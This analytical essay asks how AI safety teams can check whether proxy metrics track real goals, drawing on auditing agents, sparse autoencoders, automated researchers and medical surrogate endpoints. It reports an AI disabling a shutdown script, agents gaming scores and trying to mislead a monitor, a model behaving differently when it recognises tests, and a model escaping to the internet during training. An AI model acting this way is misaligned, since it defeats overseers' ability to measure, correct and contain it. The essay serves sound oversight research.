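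In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed measuring progress by how often auditing agents succeed on a standard set of flawed models. Under his proposal, an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise that success rate. Suppose an agent finds the hidden flaw in 40 of 100 attempts, and in 55 of 100 when given a new tool that searches the model's training data by meaning. The tool raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, and anyone can compare it with a rival tool by running the agent again with the rival.

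Other fields already work to a number. People who design model architectures, for example, agree that a better architecture predicts text more accurately for a given amount of computing power. Marks thinks alignment research suffers from having no such agreement. Newcomers don't know what to work on. Nobody can tell which lines of research deserve more investment, so people argue about it and defer to a few prominent figures, who disagree with one another. Researchers may learn whether a project was any good only from how people receive the finished paper.

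One of his examples is *model diffing*, comparing two versions of a model to see what training has changed. Researchers tend to judge a new diffing method by whether its results seem right. Marks would instead give the method to an auditing agent and count how often the agent discovers, for instance, that training on insecure code has made a model behave badly in general.

He did not think the measure was ready. For open-ended audits there was only one good test model, so he and his colleagues had to use it both to develop their agent and to score it. He estimated that building that model had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. He also wanted tests based on flaws that had arisen naturally, such as the sycophancy in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Without such tests, researchers might develop tools that work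 only on planted flaws.

### Would the score mislead people?

In the replies to Marks, Richard Ngo objected to the whole idea of working to a metric. In his view, the greatest scientific advances change the concepts people use to describe a problem, so nobody can design a test for them beforehand. If physicists after Galileo had settled on a set of numbers to improve, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they could not have known which numbers mattered. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimise a proxy someone else designed. He thinks their uncertainty about what to work on is appropriate in such a confusing field, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people.

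Marks agreed with Ngo about bad metrics, but replied that he was defending one particular measure and that Ngo had not explained what was wrong with it. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. His example was the atomic physicists who, in 1945, produced a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

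Their disagreement is therefore about whether finding planted flaws is a good problem to set. Ryan Greenblatt, who was broadly sympathetic to the proposal, doubted that the test models would resemble the cases that worry him most. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so an auditor can often expose those aims just by putting the models in many situations and watching what they do. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the most dangerous models. If he is right, researchers could spend years raising a score with methods that would fail on those models. This is a more serious problem for Marks than Ngo's objection, because it applies even if one likes metrics.

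Fabien Roger expects most auditing methods to work either nearly always or hardly ever on a given flaw, so a tool that raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% matters much less than one that clearly finds the flaw. He thinks most of the value lies in building models whose flaws existing methods can't find. Marks accepted that this was the hard part but still wanted the agents because they make the test repeatable, whereas a human investigator who has learned the answer can't take it again.

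Anthropic has since built *AuditBench*, a larger set of 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers gave an auditing agent 13 combinations of tools. The most effective tools used a second model to write varied prompts for the suspect model, without looking inside it. Tools that did look inside helped mainly with the easier targets. This fits Greenblatt's concern, since questioning works best on models that are poor at hiding things.

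The study also found that some tools produced accurate evidence when researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it could not pick out the useful evidence or turn it into a correct hypothesis. Marks's measure was useful here because anyone who tested only the tools would have overrated them.

### Judging a tool by its reconstruction error

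Researchers in *interpretability*, who study what happens inside models, already had metrics to improve. As a model processes text, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything to a person. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate program trained to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will stand for a recognisable concept, such as a question or an intention to do harm.

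Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so researchers used the features to rebuild the original activity and measured the difference between the two, called the *reconstruction error*. They considered an autoencoder better if it had a lower error with the same number of active features.

Suppose the signal for harmful intent accounts for 1% of the variation in a model's activity. One autoencoder drops it but reproduces everything else perfectly, so its error is 1%. Another keeps the signal but reproduces the rest less accurately, and its error is 5%. The first scores better, although it is useless for detecting harmful requests.

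Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on the team's attempt to put them to practical use. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make some useful task easier if they were going to help with ambitious goals later.

Smith and colleagues compared autoencoder features with a *linear probe* for detecting harmful requests from the internal activity of Gemma 2, one of Google's smaller models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activity by a fitted weight and adds up the results. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 similar ones for checking. A further 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included jailbreaks that neither method had seen. Some of these prompts only looked dangerous, because they asked the model to do something harmless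 with a dangerous request, such as repeat it in capital letters.

Smith and colleagues scored the linear probe by how often it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.0 on both familiar sets and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar one. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. A detector using about 20 features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected a few clear concepts to carry over better than a mass of weights. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

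They also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' copies of the activity. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than probes trained on the original activity.

| Prompts | Original autoencoder | After further training on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| Similar prompts | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 0.048 | 0.039 |

If these losses are on the same scale as the probe's scores, a loss of 0.048 means putting a harmful and a harmless prompt in the wrong order about one time in 20, instead of less than one time in 1,000. The loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. Someone who checked only familiar prompts would have concluded that the copies kept nearly everything that mattered.

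The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues removed such clues before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly favoured it. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, obtained similar benefits from simpler methods and found that autoencoders did not consistently improve on other classifiers across many datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe several results that looked promising until they tried harder to find a good simple alternative.

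The most direct evidence against using reconstruction error as a metric comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Real models may be organised differently, but the result shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features.

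Smith and colleagues did not treat their own result as conclusive, because harmful intent may not be a simple concept inside the model, or better autoencoders might capture it. They still made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority because of the number of disappointing results from several groups, since a real breakthrough should have produced clear successes more easily. They kept the existing autoencoders as a tool for exploring odd behaviour.

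### Choosing the goal first

The team later proposed a different approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers should first choose a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and then a proxy task that they can try on today's models and that gives a clear result. A proxy task is good if success at it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. Reducing reconstruction error fails this test, because the team could not say how low the error had to be or what an autoencoder could do once it was that low.

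Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this technique, which is much simpler. The result isn't conclusive because the subtraction itself could have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, although the DeepMind team doubts that it did.

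A proxy task can stop tracking its goal, just as reconstruction error did. The team's example is a lie detector that catches a model only if it writes "I should lie now" in its reasoning. The detector would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies strategically. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a task could diverge from its goal, and replacing the task if it does. This is sensible advice, but researchers may be reluctant to look for faults in a task they are doing well on.

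*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and a metric together because the metric takes over. That seems too strong, since a proxy task can test understanding. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about whether to finish its task first. They predicted that clearer instructions would solve the problem. Once they told the model that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The prediction could clearly pass or fail, and it didn't give the team a score to spend months improving.

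Researchers also disagree about when to use such tasks. Lindsey finds them useful for checking a final result but not much help during the research, when his team mostly follows its curiosity. The DeepMind team thinks following curiosity works for people with unusually good judgement, but advises most others to check their progress after a couple of weeks. Ngo objected to this too, pointing out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should work that way, but thinks too many already do.

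### Agents that do research for a score

The case for working to a number is strongest when the research consists of trying many variations on known methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this kind of work to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study for Anthropic. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, and asked the agents to find ways of training small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) to show these failures less often.

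For each failure, other agents first surveyed the research literature. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one repeated the same steps:

1. It read the survey and the scores so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper explaining it.
2. A monitoring model checked that the code followed the rules and matched the paper.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
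4. A separate program tested the result and posted the score for all five agents to see.

The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or see any test questions. Each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. An agent's score was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so it couldn't do well by neglecting one of them. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40%. If it closes none of the gap on the third benchmark, the score is zero.

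The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

### How fair was the comparison with people?

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

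Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. These figures are not directly comparable, because the agents' figure averages only the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all six researchers' single attempts. A run tried more than 150 methods. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method on deception did only 20% better than the best human one.

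The people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them. This especially hurts under a geometric mean, because an idea that fails on one benchmark gets zero even if a small change would fix it. The agents' result also benefited from being the highest of many scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a typical error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points above average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest between people and agents.

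The difference in cost is more convincing. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the small models. One researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Ngo might reply that we should expect this when the goal is a fixed score. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, so the agents were mostly refining an existing idea.

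### Were the gains real?

For the most important check, Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark per failure from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods and tested their choices with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and also worked on other models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

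This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn the tests. But Petri is another proxy, and the same Claude model both ran the conversations and judged them. When agents had to propose more original methods in an extra experiment, their sycophancy method scored at least as well as the usual one on the benchmarks but worse on Petri, so a higher benchmark score did not always mean better behaviour elsewhere.

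The check for lost abilities was weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But each test had 200 or 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 percentage points to count. Every method passed, even though scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

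If training had no effect on this ability, and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about one time in 1,000. The results are not fully independent, since they use the same 200 prompts, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the check rules out only a collapse. Anthropic's public summary omits this caveat and describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities".

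Another model read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor, and some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised, and Anthropic notes that future models may reveal less of it in their reasoning.

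In a final experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours they closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents were trying to raise the Petri score, so it was no longer an independent check. The two versions could score similarly on Petri and still differ in ways it does not measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements from any of their experiments would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

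They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. This division of work would also answer part of Ngo's objection, if developers use the time they save on problems without a score. Agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare for a benchmark to exist. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on such failures could fall behind growth in models' capabilities.

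## How can one test whether a partial measure still tracks the overall goal?

A refusal score can rise because a model has become safer or because it has learned to pass the test. A developer can't tell which from the score alone, and needs a second, independent measure that measures the harm more directly.

Suppose a developer tracks both for a year:

| Quarter | Dangerous test requests refused | Confirmed misuse cases per million conversations |
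|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 12 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 9 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 9 |
| 4 | 99.2% | 13 |

Until the summer, both columns suggest that safety is improving. In the last quarter, the refusal score is at its best but misuse is at its worst. If the developer handles 100 million conversations a quarter, the rise from 9 to 13 means 400 extra cases, far more than chance would explain. The rise could still have an innocent cause. For example, if the developer hired more investigators in the autumn, they would confirm more cases even if misuse had not increased. The developer should therefore keep its definition of misuse and its search effort constant, or run the old and new methods side by side for a while when it changes them.

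The second measure must also be free of whatever might distort the first. OpenAI's user tests of the flattering version of GPT-4o were a poor check because they relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the company had also used in training.

### Early signs in place of survival

Medical researchers have the most developed methods for checking a proxy. It can take more than ten years to learn whether a cancer drug prolongs life, so many trials measure a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier sign such as whether tumours shrink. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use surrogate endpoints as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

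The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. He wanted a surrogate for which a test of "no effect" would also be a valid test of "no effect" on the true outcome, according to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods. Researchers often turn his idea into four conditions, which a study of multiple sclerosis, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, applies in turn:

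1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the whole benefit to come through the surrogate. A hypothetical blood pressure drug shows why this matters. Patients whose pressure is under control have a 10% chance of dying during the trial, and the others have a 30% chance. The drug triples the number of patients under control, but it may also harm the heart directly.

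| Group of 1,000 patients | Pressure under control | Deaths among those under control | Deaths among the rest | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 200 | 20 | 240 | 260 |
| Drug with no other effect | 600 | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Drug that adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk | 600 | 90 | 140 | 230 |
| Drug that adds 10 percentage points | 600 | 120 | 160 | 280 |

The drug with no other effect meets all four conditions. With 5 extra points of risk, the drug still saves lives, but someone who looked only at blood pressure would expect 80 fewer deaths and get 30. With 10 extra points, the drug kills more people than it saves, even though it still controls pressure very well and patients with controlled pressure still die less often than the others.

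Statisticians call this last case the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the sign, and a better sign goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013) warns in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* that this can happen even when the sign and the outcome are strongly correlated.

Checking Prentice's fourth condition would reveal the paradox in this table, but the condition is hard to verify in practice. A small trial may find no significant further effect because it has too few patients. Even in a large trial, the comparison can mislead because doctors measure the surrogate after treatment starts, so randomisation no longer guarantees a fair comparison between patients with the same surrogate result (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*). A patient who reached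 normal pressure without the drug may have been healthier to begin with than one who needed it.

### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong thing

The best-known case of the paradox concerns heart attack survivors. Those with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

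In the trial, researchers first tried the drugs on each patient. They then randomly gave either the active drug or a placebo to only those patients whose extra beats had diminished. By March 1989 that was 1,727 of the 2,309 people recruited, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Everyone in the comparison had therefore already shown the desired change in the surrogate, which favored the drugs.

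They stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial early because too many patients on those drugs were dying. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
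| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, and the investigators could not explain the mechanism.

Doctors who prescribed these drugs outside a trial would have had trouble noticing the harm, because they would have seen the extra beats disappear, and some deaths are expected among people with damaged hearts. Comparison with the placebo group made the harm visible. An AI developer that applies a new safeguard to all its users at once has no comparison group, so it may not be able to tell whether a later change in misuse came from the safeguard.

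### Patients or trials?

The extra heartbeats did predict which patients were likely to die, but it was a mistake to infer that reducing them would reduce deaths. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) separate two kinds of evidence that people often confuse. Individual-level evidence shows that patients with a better surrogate result do better later, while trial-level evidence shows that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. To establish the trial-level link, researchers need many randomised trials that measured both. They calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome in each trial, then check how well the first predicts the second across trials.

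The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. It runs from 0 (no use for prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction). Two surrogates in breast cancer had very different results:

| Surrogate | Outcome | Evidence | Individual-level link | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left in the tissue after drug treatment before surgery | Time without a relapse or similar event | 12 trials, 11,955 patients | Strong: 56% lower risk | 0.03 |
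| Time without a relapse, in patients with HER2-positive tumours | Survival | 8 trials, 21,480 patients | Strong: correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 |

Both surrogates help a doctor predict how a patient will fare, but only the second helps much in judging a new drug. Using it could roughly halve the wait for results, because a fifth of the patients had relapsed or died after about six years, while a fifth had died after about 13 years.

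Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a strong individual-level link may fail at the trial level. The treatment may affect survival other than through the surrogate, as in CAST. Healthier patients may do better on both measures, so the two correlate even if using a drug to improve the surrogate does not improve survival. Doctors may also respond to the surrogate, for example by giving stronger treatment to patients who still have cancer after the first drug. Those patients then survive longer than they otherwise would, so a drug with a worse surrogate result can have the same survival rate.

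This third reason matters for AI developers because it can make a good measure look useless. Suppose a company assigns extra human reviewers to any model with a poor safety score. If the reviewers do their job, models with poor scores will cause no more harm than models with good ones. An analyst who saw no correlation between scores and harm might recommend dropping the score, even though it directed the reviewers to the models that needed them.

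A validated measure can also stop tracking the goal over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease got worse was an excellent surrogate for survival in ten older trials, with a trial-level R² of 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to better treatments for patients whose disease had progressed, which affected survival after the period the measure covers.

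Many surrogates in use would fail this test. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of the surrogates had a trial-level correlation with survival of 0.7 or less (an R² below about one half), and only 23% reached 0.85. In an older analysis of 109 trials that relied on a surrogate, only 37 reports discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

### Changes as trials

For an AI developer, the counterpart of a trial is a change, such as a new training method or a stricter filter. Individual-level evidence is a finding that models with better test scores cause fewer problems in use. It helps the developer choose between finished models, but it doesn't show that training a model to score better will reduce those problems. To learn whether it will, the developer needs a record of how each past change affected both the score and an outcome such as confirmed misuse.

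Few developers are likely to have a long enough record of changes for any one safety measure. If eight changes show a correlation of 0.7 between their effects on the measure and their effects on the overall goal, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.94. With 300 changes, it narrows to between 0.64 and 0.75.

Technology companies have hundreds of past A/B tests, in which they tried a change to an ordinary product on a random group of users. A company may want to know whether users will still come back a year later, but it has to decide on the change within weeks. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses 307 A/B tests of a large recommendation system to work out which short-term measures best predict the long-term one.

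They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between the effect an experimenter will *observe* on the proxy and the *true* effect on the long-term outcome. It comes to

quality = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ real variation)

where the true correlation is the one between the real effects on the two measures, the noise is the random error in a single experiment, and the real variation is how much changes actually move the proxy. Both are variances. A proxy can thus be poor because it points in the wrong direction or because it is too noisy to read.

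The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, but in a small experiment its noise is 15 times its real variation. Its quality is then 0.8 ÷ √(1 + 15) = 0.2. Proxy B has a true correlation of 0.4, and its noise equals its real variation, so its quality is 0.4 ÷ √(1 + 1) = 0.28. B is therefore the better proxy in the small experiment. With 100 times as many users, the noise shrinks a hundredfold, and A becomes the better proxy, with a quality of 0.75 compared with 0.40 for B.

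The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect past experiments that measured both the candidate proxies and the long-term outcome.
2. Estimate how much of the apparent agreement is noise. The same users supply both measurements, so chance errors tend to move them together and make the proxy look better than it is.
3. Find the weighted mix of proxies with the highest quality for an experiment of the planned size.
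4. Test the mix on experiments that played no part in choosing it.

On held-out experiments, the mix of proxies that Tripuraneni and colleagues chose had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy and 0.03 for the worst. Specialists had picked all three single proxies because they seemed relevant to long-term satisfaction, so a plausible measure can be nearly useless.

Even a proxy quality of 0.30 is modest. Under the assumptions Tripuraneni and colleagues use, such a proxy moves in the same direction as the outcome about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure includes many changes with effects too small to matter. A proxy with a quality of 0.9 would still move in the opposite direction from the outcome about one time in seven.

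Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe how to allow for this risk by working out how large a gain on the proxy has to be before harm becomes unlikely. Suppose the average change has no effect on either measure, and the correlation between the two effects is 0.7. If a new change improves the proxy by half the typical amount (half a standard deviation), the chance that it makes the outcome worse is 31%. That chance falls to 16% for a gain of one standard deviation and 2.5% for two. A developer could require a gain of about 1.7 standard deviations to keep the risk at 5%.

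All this assumes that new changes resemble old ones, as Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge. A drug that works in a new way breaks this assumption, and a new kind of AI training could too. It is safer to keep measuring the outcome where possible, even after choosing a good proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes combining the two measures, giving the proxy more weight the better it has tracked the outcome in past experiments. It also suggests running many small experiments when the proxy is excellent, and fewer, larger ones when it is poor.

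### Checking what a filter let through

A safety team can often build an outcome measure by examining what its own measure missed. Suppose a filter for dangerous requests catches 1,000 and passes 100,000 other messages. The team can't judge the filter from the 1,000 catches alone, because nobody knows how many dangerous requests are among the messages it passed.

Reading all 100,000 would take too long, so the team draws 5,000 of them at random and has people read those. They find 10 dangerous requests that the filter missed. Then:

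- the miss rate among passed messages is 10 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2%;
- 0.2% of 100,000 is about 200 missed requests;
- there were about 1,200 dangerous requests in all, so the filter caught 1,000 ÷ 1,200, or 83%.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only ten misses. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 96 to 368 missed requests, which puts the catch rate between 73% and 91%. The readers may also overlook some dangerous requests. If they recognise only half of those they read, the filter missed about 400 and its catch rate is 71%.

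The sample has to be random. If the readers choose messages that look suspicious, they will find more misses but can no longer use the count to estimate the total. They should also work independently of the filter, since a second filter with similar training would tend to miss the same messages.

OpenAI samples in this way when it monitors its own models. Detectors that use little compute check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns and send suspicious cases to a second model for review. OpenAI is still assessing whether the detectors can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the second model a random 5% of the cases they don't flag, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. The second model may also miss some kinds of misbehaviour, so people need to check some of its decisions.

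Checking what a filter let through can greatly change how effective it appears, as Facebook's figures from 2021 show. The company publicly reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found about 97% before any user complained. In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal estimates that the posts Facebook's automated systems removed accounted for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the platform.

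Both figures could be right because they measure different things. If a company removes 4,000 of 100,000 hateful posts, and its software found 3,880 of those 4,000 before users complained, the company can report 97% although it removed only 4% of the hateful posts. It could raise the 97% by making it harder for users to complain. The Journal reported that Facebook made changes in 2019 that reduced complaints and made the software look more successful.

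Facebook replied that removal was the wrong thing to focus on, since Facebook also reduced how many people saw some harmful posts. It preferred to measure *prevalence*, the share of all content views that were of hate speech, which it estimated from a sample of what people saw. It said prevalence had almost halved over three quarters, to about 0.05%. Prevalence measures the harm much more directly than the 97% figure does, provided that the reviewers recognise hate speech in every language they sample.

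### What a clean record proves

If no misses had turned up in the 5,000 messages, the filter might be perfect, or the readers might have been lucky. If each message has a probability *p* of being a miss, the chance of seeing none in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So with no failures in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

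| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

For the 5,000 clean messages, the limit is 0.06%, which allows for up to 60 misses among the 100,000. The team could claim a catch rate of at least 94%, but not 100%.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred versions of the same question are closer to one trial than to 300. Trials drawn from past users don't represent an attacker who keeps searching for a weak point. Evaluation awareness also breaks the rule, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

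### Planted faults

Random sampling works badly when dangerous cases are very rare. If one message in a million is dangerous, 5,000 random messages will almost certainly contain none. A team can instead plant its own dangerous cases and count how many the safeguard catches.

Airport security services test whether their screening works by sending people through checkpoints with fake weapons. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Counting the weapons confiscated from ordinary passengers could not have revealed this failure rate, because the count excludes the weapons that screeners missed.

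Engineers can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an engineer hides 50 faults in a program, and testers find 40 of them along with 20 real ones. If the testers are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found 80% of the real faults, so there were about 25 and five remain. But if they are half as likely to find a real fault as a planted one, they have found only 40% of the real faults, and 30 remain.

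How well planted cases test a measure depends on how realistic they are. People plant faults that they can imagine, and the designers are likely to have imagined the same ones. Two precautions are to have outsiders write the cases and to base them on faults that random sampling has found in real use. The people on duty shouldn't know when a test is coming, or it will measure how well they perform when they expect one. In a monitoring system, the planted case should also go through the whole process, from the first alert to the person who has to stop the model, because catching almost every case achieves little if nobody reads the alerts at night.

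### Held-out tests

A held-out test shows whether a team has improved the behaviour or only the answers to particular questions. The developer writes 2,000 questions, splits them at random into two sets of 1,000 and gives one set to the team. Someone outside the team keeps the other. The model should score about the same on both at the start.

Suppose a system scores 90% on both the team's questions and a held-out set, with 1,000 questions in each. Six months later, it scores 99% on the team's questions and 94% on the held-out ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than two points, so the extra five points almost certainly come from adapting to the team's questions. The four-point gain on the held-out set is real improvement on this type of question, but a manager who saw only the team's score would think the system had improved by nine points.

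The held-out set loses its value as people use it. If the team submits 50 versions and keeps the one with the best held-out score, it has begun to select for luck on those questions too. The person who keeps the set can limit how often the team may use it and report only whether the model passed. Ulurmak and Kurban describe how the LiveBench benchmark instead draws new questions from recent sources, so that earlier models can't have seen them in training. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the developer should also give them to an older model for comparison.

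A held-out set cannot reveal problems that the original questions don't cover. If all 2,000 questions are single messages, the model could do equally well on both halves and still give in during a long conversation. The developer needs a different kind of test, or data from real use, to find that problem.

### Replaying past incidents

When a safeguard has failed, a developer can run the recorded events through the new version to see whether it would have worked. OpenAI did this with the attack on Hugging Face and, according to Business Today, reported that its newer monitors would have alerted staff long before the breach. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that result.

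Replaying a past incident tests a safeguard on events that really happened, so the case can't be dismissed as unrealistic. But engineers usually build the new safeguard with the old incident in mind, so a success is weaker evidence that the safeguard works. If a developer has records of 12 incidents, it can let the engineers study eight and keep four for the test. It should also replay several ordinary weeks to check for false alarms, because a monitor that raises an alarm every minute will catch every past incident, but staff will soon ignore it.

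The recording also can't show how an agent would react to a new obstacle. In a real attack, the agent might try something else or become more careful about what it wrote down. An early alert also prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and replaying the recording through the monitor alone doesn't test that. The developer can add an unannounced drill in which staff receive the alert and have to decide whether to stop the work.

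### When the outcome is too rare to count

Each of these methods needs either actual harms to count or realistic imitations of them. Catastrophes are too rare to correlate with a score, so people usually use near misses instead.

The American insurance official Herbert Heinrich drew wide attention to near misses in 1931 when he estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce disasters in proportion. This inference holds only where small and large accidents have the same causes, which was not the case at Texas City.

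In CAST, the researchers also recorded nonfatal events, such as fainting and dangerous heart rhythms. These were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups, while deaths were more than twice as common with the drugs. Anyone who used the nonfatal events as a stand-in for deaths would have judged the drugs harmless.

Near misses are most useful when they are a known step toward the harm. Business Today reports that when an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. A count of such escapes measures how often containment fails and the company has to depend on its remaining safeguards, such as monitoring.

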